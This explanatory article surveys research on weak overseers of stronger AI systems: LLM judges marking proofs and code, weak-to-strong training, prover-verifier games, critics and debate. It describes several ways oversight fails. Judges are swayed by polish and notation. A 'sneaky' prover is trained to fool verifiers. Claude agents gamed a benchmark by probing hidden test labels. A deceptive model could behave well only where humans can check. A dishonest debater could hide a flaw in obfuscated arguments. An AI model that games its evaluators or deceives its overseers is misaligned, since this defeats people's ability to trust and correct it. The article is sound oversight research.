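A short solution can still be dense, since a one-line formula consists almost entirely of notation. For *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had 48 experts mark more than 1,300 AI proofs of university-level problems, then had seven judge models mark the same proofs. The paper reports how marks related to the density of mathematical typesetting for three of the judges. Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick tended to give denser proofs higher marks, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.16, while GPT-5.2 Pro showed no significant link.

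These correlations are weak, accounting for less than 3% of the variation in marks. They also don't separate density from quality, since a good proof might contain more mathematics than a bad one. But GPT-5.2 Pro's marks were close to the experts', so if denser proofs were generally better, its marks should have risen with density too. This suggests the other two judges were responding at least partly to appearance. Such a judge could give a slightly higher mark to a compact page of symbols, whether right or wrong, but not to a short proof written mostly in words.

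Overall leniency was a much larger problem. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, and the judges' errors were as follows (the approximate figures follow from each judge's overall pass rate):

| Judge | Flawed proofs accepted | Sound proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 74.8% | About 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 38.0% | About 9% |

DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate of 72.2% was the closest to the experts', but partly because its false acceptances and false rejections cancelled out.

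Some judges were too strict in particular fields. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 marked proofs about 0.15 lower than the experts did, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gonzalez and colleagues attribute this to the judges marking proofs down for omitting steps that specialists consider routine. This directly penalises short correct proofs. In combinatorics, by contrast, Llama 4 Maverick marked proofs 0.36 too high, so a wrong proof had a much better chance of being accepted, whatever its length.

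Ma and colleagues found the same two tendencies in their best automatic grader, which gave proofs too many marks about as often as too few. It sometimes treated a fatal gap as a minor omission, and sometimes withheld credit because a trivial step was missing. A judge that can't tell which steps are trivial may find both a short correct proof and a short wrong one incomplete.

### Polished but wrong

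Good presentation can lead a judge to overrate a flawed proof. Ma and colleagues had o3 mark proofs with and without the reference material, then examined the 20 cases where the two marks differed most. In 80% of them, the proof had a sophisticated presentation but a fundamental logical error. o3 gave one such proof 7 out of 7 without the reference material, but only 1 with it, because it identified that a central inequality fails for some values.

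The 80% would be more convincing alongside the same figure for a random selection of proofs. Reasoning models usually write fluent proofs, and most of the proofs in this dataset were seriously flawed, so a random selection might also contain many polished but wrong ones. The examples do show that o3 could find the errors despite the polish once it had a correct solution to compare with.

Without the reference material, o3 scored the worst proofs about 1.7 points higher and the best ones about 0.8 points lower. Its scores moved towards the middle, as you would expect from a marker who can't tell how far an argument has got. This would help wrong proofs and hurt right ones, whether they were short or long. The studies of presentation don't show that a judge fooled by a polished ten-page proof would also be fooled by a polished half-page one, which has much less room for lemmas and technical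 vocabulary.

### Can the judge solve the problem itself?

A better predictor of a judge's reliability may be whether it can do the task. On problems that o3 couldn't solve, it gave proofs 1.4 points more when it had no reference material, and on problems it could solve, 0.9 points less. This is suggestive, but the problems o3 can't solve probably also have the worst proofs, and o3 was too generous to bad proofs anyway.

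Gozel (2026) ran a more specific test in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 96 programs for a small Python task, in batches of eight. Half of each program's score came from visible tests and half from a judge model. The two highest-scoring programs seeded the next batch. Hidden tests, which did not affect selection, showed which programs were correct.

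One task was to merge intervals that overlap or touch. For example, [1, 2] and [2, 3] should become [1, 3], but [1, 2] and [3, 4] should stay separate because nothing covers the space between 2 and 3. The winning program merged the second pair because it added 1 to the end of each interval before checking whether the next one touched it. None of the visible tests would reveal this error.

The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, found the faulty line, described correctly what it did, and cited it as a reason for a perfect score. When Gozel asked Opus 4.8 to solve the task itself, two of its three attempts failed, and its answers contained variants of the same misconception. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, did much better:

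| Judge | Solved the task itself | Wrong programs with high scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 attempts | 90 of 96, then 93 of 96 in a second run |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 of 3 attempts | 4 of 96 |

Opus 4.8 was the weaker overseer on this task, although a general ranking would have placed it above the other model. The fault was tiny, a stray "+ 1", and length and presentation had little to do with Opus 4.8's approval. It read the program correctly but misunderstood what the program was supposed to do. Running the program on the intervals from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 4 wouldn't have helped, because Opus 4.8 already knew what the output would be and thought it was correct.

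This is very little evidence for a general rule. Gozel, who is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, tested only four tasks and found a gap between scores and correctness on two. The contrast between the judges comes from one task and a single run with Haiku 4.5. Three attempts each is too few to rank them as solvers. If they were equally good and had four successes in six attempts between them, there would be a 40% chance that one had three successes and the other had one. The difference between 4 and 90 wrong programs is much larger, but each batch built on the last, so one early mistake by the judge could account for most of the 90.

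### Making the judge answer first

If judging a solution depends on being able to solve the task, one remedy is to have the judge solve the task before it sees the candidate solution, and accept the candidate only if the answers match. The candidate's length, notation and polish should then matter much less. Gozel found 24 relevant default set-ups in eight popular evaluation packages, and none of them did this. Nine had the judge work through the problem, but with the candidate's answer already visible.

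On the interval task, answering first eliminated the problem. No wrong program got a high score in either run, and the judge's recorded answer was correct. But Opus 4.8 had solved the task in only one of three separate attempts. If that is its true success rate and each run used a fresh attempt, its chance of being right in both runs was one in nine. So either it was lucky or three attempts gave a poor estimate of its ability.

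On the other task with a gap, reading durations written as text, neither judge produced a correct solution in three attempts. Making Opus 4.8 answer first increased the number of wrong programs with high scores from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. In one run, the programs ended up with exactly the same hidden-test score as the judge's own wrong answer.

A judge that has the wrong answer therefore approves a solver who makes the same mistake, and it may reject one who gets the answer right, as the checking models in *Variation in Verification* often did on hard problems. An elegantly simple solution that everyone else has missed is especially likely to be rejected this way, since a judge that hasn't seen the insight will probably settle on a different answer.

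Gozel recommends testing in advance whether a judge can do the task. The test cost about 15 pence for Opus 4.8 and 3 pence for Haiku 4.5. Testing is a sensible precaution for routine work, but it requires hidden checks that somebody knows are correct. The overseer may have no way to write those checks for a problem that only the strongest system can solve.

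## What does a strong model learn from a weak overseer's verdicts?

A model trained on an overseer's verdicts may learn the overseer's mistakes, but its knowledge of the task may also let it do better than those verdicts. *Weak-to-strong training*, which trains a stronger model on labels from a weaker one, relies on the stronger model doing better than those labels.

The best-known experiment comes from OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024), first released in December 2023. The researchers trained a small language model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct labels to see how well the student could have done. The small model stands in for a human overseer, and the student for a system that outperforms people. The models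 belonged to the GPT-4 family and are long out of date, but researchers still use the design.

Burns and colleagues measured success by the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student − overseer) / (ceiling − overseer)

The ceiling is the score of the large model trained on correct labels. If the overseer scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered 15 of the 30 points, so the PGR is 50%. The PGR is zero if the student only copies its overseer and negative if it does worse.

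| Task | What the student predicts | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | A yes/no label, such as whether an answer is correct | Over 20% even with very weak overseers, and often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | The best move | Near zero with the weakest overseers, but sometimes over 40% when the gap was small |
| Reward modelling | Which of two chatbot replies a person preferred | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% |

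Students beat their overseers in nearly every setting. But they recovered the smallest share of the performance gap (PGR) in reward modelling, which matters most in practice because developers use it to train chatbots on human approval. Letting the student first read the conversations without their ratings raised the PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points.

### How a student can overrule its overseer

The students copied some of their overseers' mistakes. They agreed with the overseer more often than the overseer was right, and when the gap between student and overseer was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every training example once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point would have raised PGR by about 15 points, but finding that point requires correct labels.

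Burns and colleagues got a bigger improvement by adding a confidence term to the training objective, which rewards the student for sticking to its own answer. If the overseer gives a solution a 20% chance of being correct and the student gives it 70%, ordinary training pulls the student towards 20%. The confidence term rounds the student's 70% up to 100% and mixes that with the overseer's 20%. For the largest students, the overseer's label eventually had a weight of one quarter and the student's rounded answer three quarters, so the new target is 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 100% = 80%.

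With these weights, the target always favors the student's answer, however sure the overseer is. The overseer has most influence early on, because the weight on the student's answer starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training. With the weakest overseer and the largest student, the confidence term raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helped less when the gap between overseer and student was small, and it made results worse on some datasets.

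A student that relies this heavily on its own answers could end up answering yes to every example. Burns and colleagues prevented this by adjusting the cut-off for a yes so that exactly half of each batch counted as yes. This suited their datasets, which they had balanced, but someone overseeing real solutions may not know what share of them is sound.

### Random and systematic mistakes

How much a student can improve on its overseer depends on the kind of mistakes the overseer makes. Suppose three overseers each judge the same 1,000 solutions, half of which are sound. The first misjudges one solution in five at random. The second rejects every short solution and the third accepts every short solution, but both judge long solutions perfectly.

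| Solutions | Accepted by the random overseer | Accepted by the one who rejects short answers | Accepted by the one who accepts short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 short and sound | 160 | 0 | 200 |
| 200 shortcuts | 40 | 0 | 200 |
| 300 long and sound | 240 | 300 | 300 |
| 300 long and unsound | 60 | 0 | 0 |

All three overseers are right 80% of the time. Suppose a student can tell these four kinds of solution apart and learns the majority verdict on each. The random overseer's student gets everything right, because most sound solutions of either length were accepted and most unsound ones rejected. The other two students copy their overseers exactly and would stay at 80% even with ten times as many verdicts. If the ceiling is 100%, the first student has a PGR of 100% and the others have a PGR of zero.

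A real student might do better, because it may already know fairly well which solutions are sound. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) shows mathematically that a student can learn the easy features of a task from its teacher and rely on its own earlier training for features the teacher can't capture. In the example, "accept sound solutions" already matches 80% of the second overseer's verdicts, so a student might learn that rule first and the prejudice against short answers later. This would fit the rise and fall in accuracy that Burns and colleagues saw.

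The confidence term could also help, partly because half the answers must count as yes. The second overseer accepts only 300 solutions, so its student has to accept 200 more. If the student already rates the short sound solutions above the unsound ones, it will choose the sound ones. But Burns and colleagues suggest that, when the true share of yes answers is unknown, developers should estimate it from the overseer's own predictions. Here that estimate would be 30%, so the student would no longer have to accept the extra 200.

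Burns and colleagues tested similar mistakes with simple classifiers on science questions. A student that could reproduce the overseer's mistakes exactly barely improved on the overseer, but a student trained on labels with the same rate of random mistakes became much more accurate than its labels. When they added random mistakes to an overseer's reproducible ones, the student averaged out the random mistakes and kept the others, so it ended up about as accurate as the overseer was before the random mistakes were added.

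In another test, they started with correct labels and flipped those of the longest examples, the shortest examples or a random selection. The PGR varied enormously even though the error rate was the same. Students often kept improving throughout training when the flips were random, but they learned the mistakes on the longest examples much faster than they learned a real weak model's mistakes. This suggests that students easily pick up a rule based on length, although the length was that of the whole example, not of a proposed solution.

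An overseer's systematic bias can also depend on the data it learned from. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, give the example of a weak model that may rely partly on the background to tell cows from camels, because most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. In their mathematical model, a student with enough labels always beats its overseer if unusual backgrounds are equally common in the data the overseer learned from and the data it labels. If the proportions differ, the student can fail to beat its overseer even with unlimited labels.

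An overseer of solutions could easily be in that position, for example if it learned from textbook problems, where short answers are normal, and then judged research problems, where they are rare. Liu and colleagues propose training the student again on the examples it is most confident about, which gave consistent gains on image benchmarks. Like the confidence term, this works only if the student tends to be right when it is confident.

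### What the chess puzzles imply

Of these tests, the chess puzzles come closest to judging an elegantly simple solution, because the answer is a single move that a weak player may not understand. PGR was close to zero with the weakest overseers, and for a given overseer, it fell as the student got larger. Training on a very weak overseer's labels even made some students play worse than the same model without this training.

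Training a strong model on a weaker model's verdicts worked better when the two were closer in size. Burns and colleagues improved their results by training in three steps instead of one, with each model supervising a slightly larger one. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) also found larger improvements in chat models when the size gap was smaller.

However, the chess overseers labelled each puzzle with the move they would have played, instead of accepting or rejecting the student's moves. They therefore had no chance to recognise a good move that they couldn't find. People can sometimes recognise answers they couldn't find, as the mathematicians who refereed AI proofs did, so the chess results may understate how well overseers do when they see the student's answer.

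*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026), a newer study, got better results from weak chess overseers by discarding most of their labels. It used puzzles with known answers to train a small network to predict, from the overseer's internal activity, whether its move was right. It then kept only the labels that the network rated most likely to be right. The table shows the percentage of test puzzles solved by the overseer, and by the largest student in each of two model families after training on different sets of labels.

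| Overseer and student | Overseer | Student, random selection of labels | Student, trusted labels | Student, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2, 1B and 13B | 28.5 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B and 14B | 6.9 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

Uzunoğlu and colleagues report that the OLMo2 student trained on trusted labels recovered 76% of the performance gap, measured from the untrained student's score of zero. Measured from the overseer's score, as Burns and colleagues define it, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 50%. For Qwen3 the PGR is 113%, which means the student did better with trusted labels than with correct ones.

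Much of Qwen3's surprisingly large gain from an overseer that solves only 7% of puzzles probably came from learning how to answer this kind of question at all. The untrained models scored zero, and training on randomly selected labels, most of them presumably wrong, worked nearly as well as training on correct ones. The OLMo2 result seems a better guide to what a student loses by learning from weak labels, which still fall well short of correct ones there.

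Filtering also favours easier puzzles, which is a concern for unusual solutions. The trusted Qwen3 labels were about 95% correct because the network selected the puzzles the overseer could solve. Labels filtered this way would contain little information about moves the overseer can't make sense of. In a separate experiment, Burns and colleagues trained models only on easy puzzles with correct answers. The models improved on average, but on hard puzzles they did no better than without this training, and sometimes slightly worse.

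The answer key also produced false rejections. When the key marked one of the overseer's trusted moves wrong, the chess engine Stockfish often rated that move above the key's. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues replaced the moves marked wrong with the key's, changing under 5% of the labels, the 14B student's score fell from 44.1% to 43.6% and the 8B student's from 38.0% to 36.2%. The falls are small, but they show that an overseer who compares each answer with a single reference can train a student away from better answers.

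### When the overseer and student share mistakes

A student can't correct its overseer's mistake if it would have made the same mistake itself. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often pairs of models gave the same answers, beyond what their accuracy alone would predict. They then ran weak-to-strong training with 12 pairs on 15 language tasks. The more alike the overseer and student were before training, the less the student gained, with a correlation of −0.85. The correlation weakened to −0.35 after they controlled for the accuracy gap between the two models, so similarity seems to matter, but much less than the first figure suggests.

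On questions that the overseer got wrong and a model trained on correct labels got right, the student was right 71.9% of the time. On questions that the overseer got right and that model got wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues conclude that the student also learned things from the overseer that correct labels hadn't taught the other model. Some of this could be chance, since two training runs of the same model can disagree. Still, a weak overseer whose strengths differ from the student's may be more useful than a slightly better one that resembles the student.

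Similarity affects judging as well as training. Judge models gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

Among 130 models from 2025 or earlier, the more capable ones made mistakes that were more alike. If this is still true, replacing a weak overseer with a stronger model could reduce the number of mistakes but increase the proportion that the student also makes. The evidence is correlational and comes from multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't show that models share a bias about short solutions. But if they did, a student would have trouble correcting it.

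Adding more overseers won't expose a mistake they all share. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a version of this for simple linear students. Comparing overseers reveals how their mistakes differ, but finding what the mistakes have in common requires some correct labels. They also show that a student inherits only the mistakes it is able to represent. In one example, two groups of overseers have the same average error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other. A student is unlikely to filter out a bias about length this way, since almost any student can represent length.

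### Do these experiments resemble the real problem?

Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results may be too optimistic. The first is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people will say, so they might learn to predict the overseer's verdict instead of the right answer. In the 2023 experiments, larger students copied fewer of the overseer's mistakes than smaller ones, perhaps because the overseers were small language models, which the students had no practice at imitating.

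To test an extreme version of this problem, they added the overseer's verdict to the text of every question, so the model could simply copy it. The average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from around 80% to 4.6% with the confidence term. No real overseer would include its verdict in the question, but a model that has read a great deal of human writing might predict a person's reaction to a half-page proof nearly as well as if it had been told.

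Their second reason is that the large models had probably seen many of the tasks in their original training data, at least indirectly. Recalling an answer that people have written down is easier than producing a new insight. As a partial check, Burns and colleagues trained image models that had never seen labels for the task. An overseer with 56.6% accuracy produced a student with 64.2% accuracy, against a ceiling of 74.9%. That is a PGR of about 42%, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on leaked answers, although people are still good at recognising objects.

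*Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification* (2025), which also uses image models, has the same problem. It acknowledges a significant gap between its simulations and the supervision of systems that don't yet exist.

Most of these experiments also train the student to copy labels, whereas developers often use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own answers. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) studied reinforcement learning with noisy rewards, with very few problems and with substitutes for correct answers. Models that quickly reached their maximum reward had memorised instead of learning, while those that improved more slowly also did better on new problems. The best predictor of this difference was whether a model's reasoning supported its final answers before training. This suggests developers should be wary of a student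 that learns to satisfy a weak overseer very quickly.

A high PGR can be misleading. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes work at Anthropic in which two people spent a week tuning earlier methods on chat preferences and reached a PGR of 23%. A team of Claude agents then reached 97% in five days. But when the researchers tried another of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise.

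The agents also found ways to score well without learning anything from the weak overseer. On math problems, they noticed the most common answer was often right, and on programming problems, they ran the code. They also worked out some of the hidden test labels by changing one prediction at a time and seeing whether their score rose. The researchers, who hadn't predicted any of this, recommend testing such methods on completely new datasets.

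None of these tests covers a student that tries to undermine its training. Ansh proposes a test in which one team trains models to sabotage a method and another team tries to make the method work anyway, but doubts that we can be very confident in weak-to-strong training when models resist it this way.

For more cooperative models, Ansh suggests training on hard problems in fields where people can judge reliably, and hoping that what the model learns carries over to fields where they can't. For short solutions, this could mean training on difficult problems with certificates, where length can't affect the verdict, then using the model on problems without them. The chess experiments give some support to using hard problems, since training on easy puzzles didn't help with hard ones. But as Ansh points out, a deceptive model could probably tell which fields people can check, and behave well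 only there.

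## Do explanations, critics and debate help a weaker overseer decide?

An overseer who can't judge a short answer alone can ask the system to explain it, ask a second model to criticise it, or have two models debate it. Each method gives the overseer more to read, which helps only if they can check some of it.

### Training a model to be checkable

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tested whether a strong model could learn to write solutions that a much weaker one can check. They used grade-school maths problems and models from the GPT-4 family, so their figures are mostly of historical interest.

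In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI researchers first rewarded a strong model only for right answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began solving each question in several ways, and its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds per solution made nearly twice as many errors judging these as they did judging solutions from a less heavily trained model.

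The researchers then trained two models against each other. The *prover*, a strong model, writes solutions. Its instructions tell it to be either helpful or sneaky. The *verifier*, which had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. Each round has two phases:

1. The researchers train the verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using known answers.
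2. They train the prover. A helpful prover earns a reward for right solutions that the verifier scores highly, and a sneaky prover for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

The solutions that fooled the verifier go into its training data for the next round, so the same trick tends to stop working. The sneaky prover needed more training each time to find a new trick.

Kirchner and colleagues collected about 16,000 judgements from 75 people. As the rounds went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were right much more often than those the model had written before any of this training, but only about as easy to judge.

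The helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as the model did when Kirchner and colleagues rewarded right answers alone. They call this shortfall a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model rewarded only for right answers.

Most adults can solve grade-school problems, so the people in this experiment were limited by time rather than ability. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about overseers who could not have found the answer. The results with verifiers of different sizes may be better evidence about the capability gap. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and the solutions were poor. A verifier as large as the prover didn't work well either, because it never became harder to fool.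 Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems.

### Does a longer explanation reveal the idea?

In one of OpenAI's examples, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. Before the training, the model worked out the father's age in two lines, 3 × 3 = 9 and 5 × 9 = 45. After five rounds, its solution was several times as long and restated each fact from the question before using it. The long version is easier to compare with the question, although the short one contained no hidden idea.

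The sneaky prover's solutions read just as smoothly. In one, it restates that Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, then multiplies 3 by 5 instead of by 3, and concludes that the father is 75. In another, it works out how much two flatmates should each pay to paint 1,150 square feet when a gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. It divides 1,150 by 400, gets 3.25, explains that nobody can buy part of a gallon, rounds up to four and charges each flatmate $100. The correct quotient is 2.875, so three gallons are enough and each should pay $75. The remark about part-gallons is sensible, but it doesn't help the reader notice the wrong division.

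An explanation is useful when it gives the overseer something to test. For example, the program for summing whole numbers that works only when n is even could come with the explanation that the numbers form pairs that each add up to n+1. This sounds as good as the explanation for the correct formula, but it implies that every number has a partner, and an overseer who writes out the pairs for n = 7 will find the number 4 left over. Adding only "by a standard symmetry argument" would make the solution longer but no easier to check.

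Kim and Lee try to avoid the legibility tax by using separate models to solve and explain. They train a solver to get right answers, then train a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier can check them, without changing the answers. In their experiment, the solver was right 57.0% of the time, and 56.9% of the translated solutions were right. A single model trained to do both jobs was right only 22.3% of the time, though Kim and Lee point out that it had no room to reason before writing, which may also have lowered its accuracy. The translations generally became shorter and better structured during training, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people found them easier to check.

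A translated explanation may not show how the solver found the answer. In the earlier thallium example, a good translator could add the calculations that the solver skipped. A developer testing the solver's ability might then credit it with a sound argument it never made.

### Can a critic find what the overseer missed?

A *critic* argues for or against a proposed answer before the overseer decides. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues gave people model-written critiques of the answers they were evaluating. With the critiques, people found more flaws at every level of severity, especially minor ones, in about the same time. They also rated the answers lower. These results don't show that people would make better decisions, because someone who finds more fault with everything will also reject more good answers.

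Nat McAleese and colleagues found in 2024 that critiques also help people find bugs in code written by models. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, cite both studies and note that critics sometimes invent problems. They also mention an earlier finding that larger models' answers are harder to criticise, but that these models are also better critics.

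A flaw invented by a critic does little harm if the overseer can test it, for example by running a program on the input the critic names. A complaint that a proof "lacks justification" is much harder for a weaker overseer to assess, and short proofs are open to this complaint because they leave out steps.

A critic can also correctly reject an answer but misidentify its flaw. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could recognise a flawed solution and, separately, whether they could identify the flaw. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at recognising flawed solutions but worse at saying what was wrong with them. The hardest cases were arguments that reached the correct verdict on a Python program for the wrong reasons. The best model identified the faulty reasoning in 40% of these cases and human experts in 26%,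 although the experts' low agreement suggests that some cases were ambiguous.

If an overseer checks the step a critic objects to, finds it sound and approves the answer, the approval could therefore be a mistake. A failed objection should reduce the overseer's suspicion only as far as the critic is good at locating errors.

### Letting the models argue

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei propose having two models take turns making short statements about a question, after which a person decides which model gave the most true and useful information. They hope that true claims are easier to defend than false ones when an opponent is looking for mistakes.

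Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a large change to a piece of software. The critic claims that one function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The change's author traces the function step by step to show that it doesn't. The critic then disputes one step, which relies on a library (code that somebody else wrote). The author cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the company runs a different version. The judge then only has to look up the version number, without understanding the rest of the change.

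*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compares debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an answer and the judge hears no opponent. Judges reached more accurate verdicts with debate on every type of task when the researchers assigned the consultant a right or wrong answer at random. Consultancy with random assignment is a weak baseline, because a judge who believed every consultant would be right only half the time. When the models could choose which answer to defend, judges were still less likely to accept a wrong answer after a debate than after consultancy.

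Kenton and colleagues also compared debate with letting the judge answer alone. Debate helped when the debaters had read a passage that the judge couldn't see. On other tasks, including mathematics and coding, the results were mixed. Checking a short proof is usually more like these other tasks, because the overseer can see the whole proof but may not understand it.

### When did a critic help?

Elasky and colleagues tested debate on tasks where the judge sees everything. They used 976 programming-contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require a model to work out a rule from examples and produce an exact grid. A strong model proposes an answer. The same model, acting as critic, then chooses whether to agree, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is right. In the consultancy version, the judge gets the proposer's defence but no critique.

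They score judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge that approves everything scores poorly on this measure, as it would on balanced accuracy.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change from consultancy to debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
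| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 points, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points, not significant |

The first Qwen pair's gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge was given simpler instructions, and Elasky and colleagues consider this figure more dependable. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight, so a critic can help an overseer that is much weaker than the solver.

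In the three pairings that improved, debate reduced false acceptances by 7 to 10 percentage points and left false rejections about the same. But the effect of a critic depended on the judge's starting bias. When Opus 4.5 saw only the proposed answer, it rejected too many right ones. Adding the critic's opening view raised its acceptance of right answers by 33 points and of wrong answers by 8.5 points. A critic might therefore help an overseer who distrusts short answers mainly by giving a second opinion that a short answer is right.

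### Why it failed on two pairings

Elasky and colleagues think debate helps only if the critic can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can, and if the judge checks what the critic says.

All the strong models were better at checking answers than at finding them, but this didn't predict where debate would help. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at classifying answers. In the two pairings that didn't improve, the critic classified answers about as well as the judge did alone.

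The judges in those pairings also did less of their own checking when they had a critic. In a sample of correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B worked through the answer itself 67–82% of the time without a critic, but only 16–31% of the time with one. Instead, it tended to summarise what the critic had said. The judges that benefited from debate did their own checking in at least 78% of the sampled verdicts, with or without a critic.

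Five pairings can't show which condition matters more, especially since both held in three pairings and both failed in the other two. Even if the critic's advantage over the judge didn't matter, there would be a one-in-ten chance that the three pairings with the largest advantages were the three that improved. Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis and suggest first testing any critic and judge on the kind of task they will face.

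### One critique did most of the work

The judges did about as well after seeing only the critic's opening view as after a full debate. In the three pairings that improved, they reached the same verdict either way 94–99% of the time. A second consultant didn't reliably help, and made the weakest judge worse.

The table shows macro-F1 on the programming problems when Qwen3.5-122B wrote the answers. In the last column, that model was also the judge.

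| What the judge saw | Qwen3.5-35B as judge | Qwen3.5-35B, simpler instructions | Qwen3.5-122B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | 66.1% | 74.6% | 80.1% |
| The answer and the proposer's defence | 69.2% | 77.4% | 80.5% |
| The answer and the critic's opening view | 84.6% | 84.7% | 84.7% |
| The full debate | 83.3% | 84.7% | 83.7% |

With a critic, the smaller judge did as well as the larger one, but it did much worse without a critic. The original instructions, which told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to work through an example itself, seem to have been partly responsible. Elasky and colleagues think these instructions led the smaller judge to overrule right answers. When they examined debates in which it had rejected a correct answer that both debaters supported, they found that it tended to invent counterexamples, often through arithmetic errors. Telling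 a weak overseer to be more suspicious can therefore cause false rejections.

The judges' scores were also within about three points of the critic's own score on every pairing that improved. A developer could have used the critic's verdicts directly and done nearly as well. A separate judge would matter more if the critic might be dishonest, but Elasky and colleagues did not test dishonest critics. Their proposer and critic were the same model, so the critic may miss the same errors as the proposer and not point them out to the judge.

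### Style and premature agreement

People judging a debate can be influenced by how the debaters argue as well as by what they say. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read one AI debate about a detective story and chose between the real culprit and an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or an anchor (an early claim meant to influence how people judge what follows). Together, these tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

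The estimates for the individual tactics ranged from about 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish that length alone sways people. The researchers kept only the manipulated debates that had changed at least one judge model's verdict, which probably makes the effect larger than it would be in ordinary debates. The result is still a concern for short answers, because a critic can write pages of objections to a proof whose defender has only a few lines to add.

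Some researchers use "debate" for a different method, in which several models discuss an answer and then vote. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), a panel of models judged whether code was correct. Before discussion, a rule that overrode only close votes improved accuracy by 0.69 percentage points, and every change it made was right. After one round of discussion, there were no votes it could override. An overseer with several critics should therefore collect their verdicts before letting them see one another's. Elasky and colleagues' critic similarly had to agree or disagree with the answer before either side made a speech.

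### Flaws that neither side can find

Debate can also fail when both sides know that an argument is wrong but neither can say where. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020). According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, it arose naturally in earlier debate experiments.

Their example is a false claim that a number is prime. If 8,051 were prime, dividing 2⁸⁰⁵⁰ by it would leave a remainder of 1. It doesn't, so 8,051 isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors, 83 and 97. Similar tests work on numbers with hundreds of digits, for which nobody knows a fast way to find the factors.

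Suppose a dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime, when it is the product of two huge primes. The debater divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. One of these ten claims is false. The opponent chooses one to dispute, and the debater divides that range into ten more. The opponent has to guess the right range in every round to reach the factor. If they guess wrong, the judge sees no specific error and may accept that the number is prime.

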